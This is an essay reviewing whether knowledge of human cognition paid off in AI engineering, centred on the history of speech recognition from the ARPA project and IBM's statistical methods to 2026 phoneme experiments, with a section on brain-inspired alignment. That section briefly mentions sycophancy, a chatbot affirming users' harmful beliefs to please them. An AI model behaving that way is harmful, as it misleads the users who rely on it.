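# Has knowledge of human cognition paid off in AI engineering, and what does that imply for brain-inspired alignment?

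## What would it mean for knowledge of human cognition to pay off?

People recognise speech, follow sentences, identify objects and learn from reward, and for about a century engineers have tried to build machines that do the same. Several sciences study how people do this, and many engineers have started from their findings. Researchers disagree about how much that helped. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Another group led by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, writing that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience" (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). Gershman (2024) reviewed the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded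 that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to brain science.

The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about what counts as a payoff. "Inspired by the brain" can describe copying a neural circuit or merely borrowing a term. Even Zador and colleagues, who are enthusiasts for brain-inspired AI, write in their 2022 paper that neuroscience and AI exchange ideas far less than they used to, and that the guidance AI still takes from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings.

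### The sciences, and two ways to build a machine

Phonetics studies how people produce speech sounds, the acoustic properties of those sounds, and how listeners tell them apart. Linguistics covers the structure of language more broadly, including grammar and meaning. Psychology studies behaviour and the mental processes behind it, while auditory and visual neuroscience study how the ear, the eye and the brain turn sound and light into nerve signals. Authors define these fields differently, which affects which field they credit for an idea. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) uses "neuroscience" broadly enough to include psychology. Under that definition, an idea from an experiment on animal conditioning counts as a success for neuroscience even if nobody examined the animal's brain.

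Engineers have taken two broad approaches. In the knowledge-based approach, experts write rules or structures that the machine applies. In the statistical approach, engineers choose a general form of model and estimate its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, from data.

The words "pat" and "bat" differ in one phoneme, a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. A phonetician knows that after the lips open, the vocal cords start to vibrate later for an English "p" than for a "b", and could write a rule telling a machine to report "p" if the delay exceeds about 25 milliseconds. A statistician would gather thousands of labelled recordings of both words, fit a probability distribution to each set, and have the machine pick the word whose distribution makes a new recording more probable.

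The statistician could also measure that delay. The threshold would then come from data, but the choice of what to measure would still come from phonetics. So whether a machine contains human knowledge doesn't distinguish the two approaches. Whatever designers build into a system before it sees data is its prior, which can be a fixed rule, like the 25-millisecond threshold, or a tendency that data can override.

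In a 1994 survey of attempts to combine the two camps' approaches, Patti Price of the research institute SRI International wrote that the camps might view each other with suspicion, if they knew of each other's work at all. Psychologists and linguists might see the automatic methods as "uninteresting collections of ad hoc ungeneralizable methods for limited domains".

### Six routes from people to machines

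Knowledge of people can reach a machine in six ways.

1. Experts write rules by hand. Radio Rex, a toy dog of the 1920s and the first machine to recognise speech according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, moved when sound energy at 500 hertz released a spring; that is roughly the lowest resonance of the vowel in "Rex".
2. Designers choose a representation or a model structure to match what people do. Many speech recognisers describe sound on the mel scale, a frequency scale fitted to how people hear pitch, finer at low frequencies than at high ones.
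3. People label data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings that began as a psychologists' project.
4. People or brains supply the measure of success. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, would pass a model only if its internal activity differs from a brain's by no more than one individual's brain differs from another's.
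5. A finding loosely inspires an algorithm. Dropout, a training method that uses only a random subset of a network's units on each example, owes its motivation to the randomness of firing neurons, according to Hassabis and colleagues.
6. Researchers recognise a working method in the brain afterwards. Wolfram Schultz found that certain dopamine neurons signal the gap between expected and received reward, a quantity that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had independently built into a learning algorithm.

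The last of these, called convergence here, is when engineers devise a method on their own and it turns out to resemble what the brain does.

These routes rely on the science in very different ways. A machine built on hand-written rules depends on a theory of how people work and will go wrong if the theory is wrong, whereas one trained on labels depends only on people's answers. A typist can transcribe a sentence correctly with no idea how hearing works, so a recogniser that learns from transcripts benefits from human cognition without necessarily benefiting from anyone's *knowledge* of human cognition. The distinction is less clear when researchers use the science to decide which data to collect. According to the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013), most speech recognition research until the mid-1990s followed acoustic phonetics in using planned speech, recorded in a laboratory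 or a quiet office. Spontaneous conversation then proved much more variable and harder to recognise.

Measures of success influence engineering indirectly, since they change what engineers aim for without specifying how to achieve it. In 2022, Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as a real one does. Such a target is useful if the goal is human-like or animal-like behaviour, but engineers may have other goals. *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* (Momennejad, 2022) distinguishes human-like behaviour, faithfulness to the nervous system, and solving an engineering problem, three goals that researchers often conflate. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Momennejad gives the example of superhuman chess programs, which are an engineering achievement but do not produce human-like sequences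 of moves.

Hassabis and colleagues think convergence between AI and the brain can count as a payoff. They argue that if an algorithm performs below expectations but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to redouble their efforts on it. That would be a real contribution, though to deciding what to work on and not to inventing the algorithm. Showing that this had happened would require a case where engineers were about to drop a method, learned that the brain used something like it, persisted, and were right, rather than just a resemblance between the method and the brain.

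### Three tests of payoff

When an engineer uses a fact about people and builds a better machine, the improvement may have come from more data, a faster computer or a more careful team. To judge whether the fact helped, we need to know whether the machine beat one built without it, with the same data and computing power.

In speech recognition the usual yardstick for such comparisons is word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken:

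WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. Five substitutions, three deletions and two insertions in a 100-word passage give a rate of 10%. The rate can exceed 100%. Soniox's *What is Word Error Rate (WER)?* gives the example of a recogniser that writes "youth in Asia" for "euthanasia", which is one substitution and two insertions against a single spoken word, or 300%.

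Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* gives a typical error rate of 5–10% for dictated newspaper text, and higher rates for conversation. A recogniser built on phonetics and tested on careful dictation could therefore look better than a statistical one tested on telephone conversations, whether or not the phonetics helped. A clean experiment removes the piece of human knowledge and keeps everything else the same.

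A gain can pass that test and still not last, so it also matters how the gain changes as data grows. Suppose a linguist expects speakers of some dialect to drop a final "t" 30% of the time, and an engineer gives this prior the weight of 20 observed words, 6 of them with the "t" dropped. The speakers actually drop it half the time. After 10 real words with 5 drops, the system's estimate is (6 + 5) / (20 + 10), or about 37%, still well below the true rate. After 10,000 words with 5,000 drops, it is 5,006 / 10,020, or 49.96%, and the linguist's mistake has almost no effect. If the engineer had made 30% a fixed rule, more data would not have corrected it.

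Now suppose the linguist had been right. The opinion would have helped a lot with 10 words, when the data are mostly noise, and hardly at all with 10,000. So a correct prior can give a real gain that fades as data accumulate, while the damage from a mistaken fixed rule can become more obvious as rival systems learn from more data. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that built-in human knowledge tends to lose out in the long run to general methods that exploit growing computing power. But a team with ten hours of recordings of a little-studied language may never collect enough data for the benefit of a correct prior to fade.

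Language technology's recent move from recurrent networks to transformers resembles a failure of this kind, but it may not count against brain-like structure in general, because the two designs also differ in other ways. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. About a decade ago, these brain-inspired networks seemed the way forward for speech and language, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. The transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's large language models, has no recurrent connections and instead marks each word with its position in the sequence. Zador, interviewed in Brain Inspired's *BI 198 Tony Zador* (2024), called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of neuro AI". But transformers also avoided a specific technical problem with recurrent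 networks, in which the error signal from the end of a long sequence degraded on its way back to earlier steps.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the knowledge caused the gain or was only used to explain it afterwards. Transformers illustrate the difficulty, because their central operation is called "attention". In 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that this operation draws on the cortical principle that processing resources must go selectively to relevant inputs. The Transmitter's essay disputes the likeness. The operation scores how strongly each pair of words in a sentence is related, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention. It also requires multiplying two sets of activity by each other, which is awkward to do with neurons.

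Even if the essay is right about the mechanism, that does not quite settle the history, because somebody could have got the idea by thinking about human attention and still built something no brain does. Loose inspiration often leads to inventions that don't much resemble the brain, while convergence produces a resemblance that knowledge of the brain did not cause. Finding the cause requires looking at dates, at what the inventors had read, and above all at whether they would have built something different had the science come out differently.

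Zador and colleagues describe every item on their list of neuroscience's contributions to AI as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". The dopamine case doesn't fit that description, because by their own account Sutton and Barto had formalised the signal independently. It might still belong on the list, since Hassabis and colleagues trace the algorithm to experiments on animal learning, but the credit would then go to psychology rather than to neuroscience in the narrow sense.

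The brain is also so complicated that people can find a precedent in it for nearly anything. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, who favours brain-inspired computing, complained in the earlier of two papers titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 workshop paper, that people with toy ideas about cognition had long been able to "find some justification in the underconstrained complexity of the brain". Aimone believes that better measurements have now ended this. He may be right, but most of the history in question predates those measurements.

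### Why alignment has a stake in this history

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, defines the aim as behaviour in line with human intentions and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, has a similar definition and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Alignment is difficult because a system that learns can learn something its makers did not want. For example, a chatbot that learns to please its users may affirm their harmful beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. Intentions and values can also conflict, since a user can intend something bad. It is also far from clear what the values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of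 94 alignment papers, concludes that the field has under-examined that question.

Brain-inspired alignment covers proposals based on a model of how people make choices, how they come to hold values, or how the brain works. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Zador and colleagues, 2024) outlines the reasoning. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they can cooperate. Evolution shaped the brain to constrain human behaviour so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. If researchers understood those constraints, they might be able to transfer them to machines.

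*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) looks to a "historically fruitful" exchange between brain science and AI for help in making AI safe. This argument loses much of its support if the exchange consisted mainly of the two fields reaching similar ideas independently, or of AI borrowing names from brain science.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own kind, so they recommend copying only selected properties of the human mind. That requires knowing which properties to select. Zador and colleagues called much the same problem the greatest challenge for brain-inspired AI in general: working out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter and which an engineer can ignore. Builders of speech recognisers and vision systems have made such selections for decades, so their record is also some evidence of how well people do it.

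Not every proposal depends on past success. In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes assumes that someone will one day build artificial general intelligence on principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's, and asks how people could use it safely, which Byrnes treats as an open technical problem. That problem would remain even if neuroscience had contributed nothing to AI so far, though the engineering record can affect how likely the assumption seems.

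## Did phonetics help machines recognise speech?

Phonetics helped, mainly by giving engineers the units to model. Expert-written rules for recognising those units did much worse. The two approaches competed mostly in the 1970s, soon after a well-known engineer attacked the whole field.

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote that speech recognition had glamour and money, but "results have been less glamorous" (quoted in IEEE's *Speech Rec*, 2021). General-purpose recognition seemed far away to him, and he suggested that people in the field ask themselves what they expected to accomplish.

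Pierce based his argument on human listeners. Following the psychologist William James, he held that memory supplies much of what we think we hear. Furui (2015), in a Japanese commentary also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts Pierce's example that native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they constantly guess what the speaker is saying. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for some years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

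Someone who accepted Pierce's point about memory could still try to build a recogniser in at least two ways, by giving the machine far more expert knowledge or by finding a simple substitute for a listener's expectations. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) mostly funded the first approach, and a group at IBM tried the second.

### The ARPA project, and who won it

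In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, recommended that speech recognisers use many more sources of knowledge. Its report distinguished six levels, from the acoustic signal through phonemes, words and sentences to meaning. Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls this in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, written with James Baker, a former student there, and another colleague.

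ARPA then funded a five-year project with unusually specific targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, and make fewer than 10% semantic errors. A semantic error meant misunderstanding the request, so a system that transcribed "the" as "a" could still pass. Phonetics was well represented among the project's consultants. Jelinek's 2009 lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, lists Peter Ladefoged, Victoria Fromkin and John Ohala, all prominent in the study of speech sounds.

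Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reviewed a series of systems built by a Carnegie Mellon group, shortly after the project ended. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for phonetics, syntax and meaning, each of which proposed or rejected hypotheses on a shared "blackboard". In a chess task, for example, the meaning module could reject a partial sentence that made no sense in the current position. Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, but only 21% on chess, for which the group had trained it carefully.

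Baker's system, Dragon, followed in 1974. It put all the knowledge into one network and attached probabilities to the steps between states. It searched every path for the one that best explained the whole utterance. Its sentence error rate was 51%, lower than Hearsay-I's, but it ran five to ten times slower.

Bruce Lowerre, another student, built Harpy in 1976 after comparing the design choices in the two earlier systems, as the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains. He kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities. Before anyone spoke, a program expanded the grammar into a network of every sentence the task allowed. It replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja". Harpy then worked through the recording from left to right,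 keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one so far.

Jelinek wrote that Dragon was "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers, and that Harpy was the best of those built on templates and hand-written rules. Reddy, however, reported in a review that Harpy was the first system to meet the project's specifications, with a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error rate of 5% on a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words. The steering committee's summary report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), also names Harpy as the operational system and reports that it got 91% of sentences correct for five speakers.

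Neither man was a neutral judge. Reddy had led the group that built both systems, and Jelinek's group at IBM had hired Baker and Janet Baker, his wife and colleague. But Reddy was writing at the time and gave measurements, while Jelinek was looking back three decades later and seems to have misremembered some of the project. He calls it a six-year effort and illustrates its task with questions about naval ships, but contemporary accounts describe a five-year project in which Harpy's task was document retrieval. Harpy therefore had the better results. The case for Dragon is that its method, the hidden Markov model, became the basis of nearly every leading recogniser for the next thirty years or so.

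Jelinek had a better complaint about how the project measured difficulty. ARPA's researchers reported the average number of words that the grammar allowed next. If a grammar has 99 points where only one word can follow and one point where any of 901 can, that average is 10, even though the machine rarely has to choose. IBM's alternative, perplexity, is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the average uncertainty per word in bits. With the 901 words equally likely, this grammar's perplexity is only about 1.07. Jelinek put the ARPA task's perplexity at about 2, roughly like choosing between two equally likely words each time, and that of IBM's own first task at about 7.

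Differences in difficulty also make it hard to say how much phonetics contributed. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company with particular expertise in acoustic phonetics, built a system called HWIM that misunderstood 56% of its test sentences, compared with 5% for Harpy. But HWIM had a harder task, because its grammar allowed an average of 196 possible next words, compared with 33 for Harpy's.

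Comparing Harpy with Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, is fairer. Hearsay-II used the same method for dividing and labelling the sound, the same vocabulary and, in one configuration, the same grammar. Its semantic error rate was between 9% and 16%, depending on the report, and it ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. Since both systems started from the same phonetic labels, Harpy's advantage probably came from how it organised the search.

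Reddy nevertheless gave phonetics considerable credit. Looking back, he thought that even Hearsay-I's design would have met ARPA's targets with the acoustic-phonetic knowledge available by the end of the project. He also called speech understanding one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge demonstrably improved both speed and accuracy. Harpy's pronunciation graphs and word-boundary rules were expert knowledge, but his review includes no test of Harpy without them, so we can't tell from it how much they helped.

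### IBM's formula

IBM began its speech research in 1972 for an odd reason. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every need, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. Managers assumed that the new group would need linguists and lent it three. But Frederick Jelinek, who took over that summer, was an information theorist, and he treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, the channel turns it into sound A, and the recogniser has to work out the most probable W:

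best W = the W that maximises P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the words that maximise P(A | W) × P(W). The acoustic model estimates P(A | W), the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say them.

Suppose a recording could be either "it was a grey day" or "it was a grade A". The sound fits the second slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.006 against 0.004. But the language model gives "it was a grey day" a prior probability of 0.0003 and the other only 0.00002. The products are

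- grey day: 0.004 × 0.0003 = 0.0000012
- grade A: 0.006 × 0.00002 = 0.00000012

"Grey day" wins by ten to one, although it matched the sound less well. As with Pierce's listener on the train, expectation corrects what was heard. Here the expectation is just a number, and a machine can get it without understanding anything about the weather.

For the acoustic model, IBM cut each recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and replaced each slice with the nearest of 200 sound symbols, which the group had derived automatically from recorded speech. A dictionary spelled each word as a string of phoneme-like units, and each unit had its own hidden Markov model. This is a chain of states, with probabilities for moving between states and for producing each sound symbol. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which one produced each symbol. The recogniser could compare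 different ways of lining up the states with the recording, so nobody had to decide in advance where one sound stopped and the next began.

The language model was harder to build, because it had to estimate how probable any English sentence was. In its first years the IBM group avoided this problem by writing a small artificial grammar and having people read out the sentences it produced, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To keep the task manageable, it had speakers pause between words and train the system on their own voices. The group still needed a model of real English, and one of the linguists, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar". Jelinek says that he never did and that the phrase became a standing joke.

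Instead IBM counted words. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it:

P(w3 | w1, w2) ≈ count(w1 w2 w3) / count(w1 w2)

If "at the" occurs 200 times in the training text and "at the office" 10 times, the model gives "office" a probability of 0.05 after "at the". But 5,000 words can form 125 billion trigrams, and no collection of letters contains more than a tiny fraction of them. If "at the harbour" never occurs in the text, the model gives it a probability of zero, and the recogniser can never output it, however clearly someone says it.

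IBM's first solution was to blend three estimates, a technique that belongs to a family called smoothing:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = λ3 f(w3 | w1, w2) + λ2 f(w3 | w2) + λ1 f(w3)

Each f is a relative frequency in the text, and the three weights add up to 1. For example, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Harbour" never follows "at the" in the text, but it makes up 0.1% of the words that follow "the" and 0.02% of all words. Its probability after "at the" is then 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00032, which is low, but the recogniser can still choose it.

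Linguists had good reason to find this approach crude. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "the keys to the cabinet" it uses only "the cabinet" and will tend to favour "is" over "are". Linguists also knew that no grammar with a finite number of states could capture a natural language. In their retrospective, Reddy and his co-authors reply that a hidden Markov model is an approximation, and using one does not commit the designer to a theory of language. The designer can add a state for any piece of the past that matters. They add that all six levels in Newell's report fit this form reasonably well. The new systems therefore kept the levels of analysis but mostly dropped the expert modules that were supposed to reason about them.

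### Why rules for sounds failed

The failure of rules was not obvious in advance, because at least one person could do what the rules were supposed to do. Victor Zue taught himself to read spectrograms, which are pictures of speech with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and darkness showing energy. In tests published around 1980, he correctly labelled more than 80% of the sounds in unfamiliar utterances without hearing them. The spectrograms therefore contained most of the information needed to identify the sounds, and an expert could explain how to find it. Zue and others later wrote some of that expertise into computer programs, but no leading recogniser came to work that way.

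In *Learning from the experience of building automatic speech recognition systems* (1996), the phonetician Mark Huckvale gives the clearest account of what went wrong, starting with feature detection. A phonetician might naturally describe each sound by how speakers produce it, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing) or where the tongue or lips close, and build a detector for each property. But speakers often omit or alter these features, and detectors make mistakes. Even for voicing, one of the easiest features to detect, Huckvale cites a detector with 5% misses and 5% false alarms. Detectors for the place of closure did worse.

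Small error rates add up quickly. If a machine needs five features to identify each sound, each detector is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of sounds. It gets every feature right for only 36% of four-sound words. A yes-or-no detector also discards information about how strong the evidence was, so later stages receive the same "voiced" whether the detector's result was nearly certain or close to a coin toss.

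Statistical recognisers gave each possible sound a probability and put off choosing between them until the words were known. Huckvale compares a knowledge-based system with a statistical one that had nearly the same phonetic accuracy, about 70% of segments correct from the signal alone. The knowledge-based system passed a list of alternatives to its dictionary, then to its syntax and meaning components. By the end, fewer than 15% of the segments in its best word sequences were correct. When the statistical system could use its dictionary and word statistics during recognition, its segment accuracy rose to 97%.

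This is an anecdote about an unnamed system, and the two systems surely differed in other ways. But it fits the other evidence, because the systems that lost were often decent at phonetics and bad at combining it with everything else. Huckvale notes that a sentence parser of the day could give acceptable structures to only about 60% of newspaper sentences. If it had been used to filter a recogniser's guesses, it would have rejected many correct ones. A trigram model encoded far less grammar but could score every sentence.

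Huckvale wanted phonetics to succeed, but he reported that he had tried for years to replace the phoneme-like segment with a more realistic account of how features overlap in time, and had not matched the ordinary segment model. His versions made decisions too early and gave poor probability estimates. He still expected progress to come from linguistic knowledge, if it fitted the probabilistic framework. He proposed a phonology that would give the probability of each pronunciation of a word, and knew of nobody working on one.

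### What IBM kept, and the remark about linguists

IBM kept quite a lot of phonetics. Its recogniser, Tangora, used about 50 phoneme-like units and a pronunciation dictionary. The group soon also used the phonetic fact that neighbouring sounds change each other, so that the "t" in "table" differs from the "t" in "stop". IBM modelled each unit together with its left and right neighbours, a combination called a triphone. The triphone for the vowel in "table", for example, is "the vowel between t and b".

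With 50 units there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible triphones, far too many to estimate from any recordings IBM could make. The group used decision trees to put contexts with similar effects together under one model. Each tree divides the contexts using a series of questions about the neighbouring sounds, typically phonetic ones such as whether the next sound is nasal. Phoneticians could suggest which distinctions might matter, and a program picked the questions that best divided the recorded data.

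Besides Petrick's unwritten grammar, IBM tried to improve the language model with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer built a statistical tagger, and tagging reached about 96% accuracy, but the tags did not usefully improve the language model. A likely reason is that the model already had the preceding words, and "the cabinet" carries more information than "article, noun".

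This is the background to the field's most quoted sentence, attributed to Jelinek: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the recogniser goes up." He may not have said exactly that, and in a milder version the linguist leaves the group. His 2005 article, *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists*, connects the remark with a talk at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania. The workshop took place in December 1988, so the article's reference list is presumably mistaken in dating the talk to 1998.

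The remark also misdescribes what happened at IBM. The three linguists were on loan from another department and returned to it around 1978. As a student, Jelinek sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser insisted that he finish his doctorate first. In the 2005 article, he maintained that IBM had always wanted to use linguistics but lacked a way to do so.

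The group's later work supports him, though people do tend to remember their old disputes generously. He said in 2009 that its members were "sure" a grammatical approach would beat their crude word counts. They commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to estimate such a model from data. They also built language models from decision trees, which improved on trigrams, but gave them up because the gain didn't justify the added complexity.

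Jelinek fairly consistently wanted to state the whole task as one probability calculation, estimate every part from real speech and text, and measure how hard a test was before making claims about the score. When he had to choose, he preferred more data to cleaner data. Linguists' knowledge had a place "wherever it fits", which in practice meant wherever someone could turn it into a probability that the recogniser could use, as was easily done with the dictionary and the triphone.

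None of this came from an experiment that removed only the phonetics. IBM's success shows that hand-written rules were unnecessary, but the group never stopped using phonemes, so we can't tell how well it would have done without them. That comparison became possible only with systems that didn't need a pronunciation dictionary.

### How the dictionary became optional

Speech recognisers still relied on phonetics when they first adopted deep neural networks. Around 2010, according to the retrospective by Reddy and his colleagues, these networks took over scoring sounds inside hidden Markov systems. They typically scored the same grouped states that earlier engineers had derived from phonemes in context, and the systems kept the pronunciation dictionary.

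End-to-end training dropped phonetics by going straight from sound to spelling. One common method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of sound, a network assigns a probability to every letter and to a "blank". Repeated letters are then merged and blanks removed, so both "c c – a – t t" and "c – a a – – t" become "cat", where the dash is the blank. Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript and adjusts the network to raise the total. It uses only recordings and their transcripts, so the network has to learn from examples that "though" and "tough" end in different sounds.

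The trade-off depends on the language and the amount of data, and researchers argued about it for years. *Phonologically Informed Tokenization for German Speech Recognition* (Witzl, Bocklet and Riedhammer, 2026) summarises the dispute. By 2003, German statistical recognisers had worked as well with letters as with phonemes. In 2018 Tara Sainath and colleagues found that letters made the dictionary largely unnecessary in end-to-end systems. In a 2019 comparison on English audiobooks, letters and word pieces did better than phonemes when the recogniser had no separate language model. Other researchers replied in 2020 that phoneme-based units were still competitive if the system could tell apart words that sound alike.

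### Do phonemes still help?

If phonemes are a correct prior, they should matter less as the amount of transcribed speech grows. Results from several 2026 experiments, which used between less than an hour and nearly a thousand hours of speech, mostly fit that expectation, with some confusing exceptions.

With plenty of training data, choosing linguistic units over purely statistical ones makes little difference. Witzl and colleagues took one pretrained speech network and fine-tuned it 40 times on 961 hours of German, changing only the units it output. Some units came from syllable boundaries, others from phoneme transcriptions, and others from letter statistics alone. On speech like the training data, word pieces chosen by frequency gave a word error rate of 14.9% and syllable-based ones 15.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

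The syllable-aware units did slightly better on two kinds of speech absent from the training data. Their word error rate was about 1.1 percentage points lower on spontaneous dialect speech and 0.9 points lower on spontaneous standard German. The dialect result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance, and both advantages reversed when the inventory grew from 512 to 2,048 units. The systems made the same typical mistakes on short function words whichever units they used, so most of these errors probably come from the speech network.

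Results for English are similar. Many recent recognisers connect a speech network to a large language model, which takes text as input. A small trained network called a projector can convert the speech network's output into the numerical form the language model uses for words. Alternatively, the speech network can write out phonemes and pass them on as text. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 960 hours of audiobooks. With the same speech network, plain phoneme strings did slightly worse than the projector, at 3.37% word error against 3.03% on the easier test set. When the researchers grouped common phoneme sequences and marked word boundaries, phonemes did slightly better, at 2.78% against 2.85%.

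Phonemes also seemed to help indirectly. With one speech network, first training it to output phonemes cut the projector system's error rate on the same test from 5.94% to 4.11%, although the language model was never given phonemes. But the comparison system's speech network had no extra training on these audiobooks, so training it to output letters might have helped as much. Li and colleagues did not test that. They also list an earlier projector-based system that reached an error rate of 1.78% by adapting both its speech network and its language model, compared with 1.97% for their best phoneme system.

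The paper's most striking result is for Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, with only 20 hours of speech for training. The phoneme route had a word error rate of 17.44%, compared with 33.58% for the projector. Both used the same frozen speech network, but the comparison favoured the phoneme route because that network had already been trained to write phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar. The phoneme route could use that training directly, while the projector had to learn a new connection from the 20 hours of speech.

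Another group's results suggest that this mattered. In *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026) also worked on Tatar, using 8.3 hours of speech and a speech network originally trained without phonemes. Passing phonemes to the language model as text gave a word error rate of 55.8%, while the projector system reached 41.6%. The two studies used different models and amounts of speech, so their error rates are not directly comparable, but the ranking of the two methods reversed. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that phonemes are good or bad for recognising Tatar.

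Magoshi and colleagues use phonemes only in preparatory training. They first train the speech network to turn sound into phonemes, and separately train the language model to turn phonemes into ordinary writing. The language model's phoneme training needs no recordings, since software can produce phonemes from text. Then they join the two with a projector and train the whole system on real speech. The table compares this with systems that skip the language model's phoneme training. Errors are counted in characters for Japanese and Chinese, and in words for Tatar and Urdu.

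| Language | Transcribed speech | Without phoneme-to-text training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10 hours | 20.8% | 11.7% |
| Japanese | 36 hours | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Chinese | 10 hours | 39.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 50 hours | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| Chinese | full training set | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Tatar | 8.3 hours | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Urdu | 8.4 hours | 29.3% | 28.4% |

In Japanese and Chinese, the benefit shrinks with more speech data, as one would expect of a correct prior, but it remains substantial on the full Chinese dataset. Writing systems probably explain much of the contrast with Tatar and Urdu. Chinese characters and Japanese kanji indicate little about their pronunciation, so practice in converting sound to writing is valuable, whereas Tatar spelling follows pronunciation fairly closely. The researchers also had much less text for Tatar and Urdu (65,000 sentences for Tatar against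 two million for Chinese) and suspect that the software produced less accurate phonemes for them.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from phonemes. The improved language models were also trained on much more Japanese or Chinese text, and Magoshi and colleagues did not run a control that used the same text without phonemes. There is some indirect evidence that phonemes helped. With 10 hours of Chinese, the share of wrong characters that had the right sound (ignoring tone) rose from 13% to 38%. This suggests that the system relied more on the sound and produced plausible but wrong text less often, which training on more text wouldn't obviously cause.

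Having a recogniser write out the phonemes before the text is a less reliable method. Earlier work in 2025 had found that it helped in Chinese. Magoshi and colleagues also found this with 10 hours of Chinese speech, where it cut the baseline's error rate from 39.1% to 18.2%. In Japanese, however, it raised the error rate from 20.8% to 24.3%. They point out that a Chinese character nearly always stands for one syllable, while a kanji's reading varies in length and depends on context.

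The smallest data sets come from two endangered languages of the Caucasus. Archi has more than 70 consonants, and Rutul also has many. In *Hard to Be Heard*, Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026) had 45 minutes of training speech for Archi and 75 for Rutul. They started with a network that already transcribed several languages into phonetic symbols and gave it a phoneme inventory for each new language. For instance, a "k" with rounded lips became a single unit instead of "k" followed by "w".

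For Archi, the new inventory alone raised the word error rate from 55.9% to 59.3%, because the network had to learn the new units from scratch. When the researchers started each new unit from the average of its parts, so that rounded "k" began halfway between "k" and "w", the rate fell to 47.9%. In Rutul, the same method cut the rate from 79.5% to 72.5%. Phonetic knowledge helped here by providing a starting point that training could adjust.

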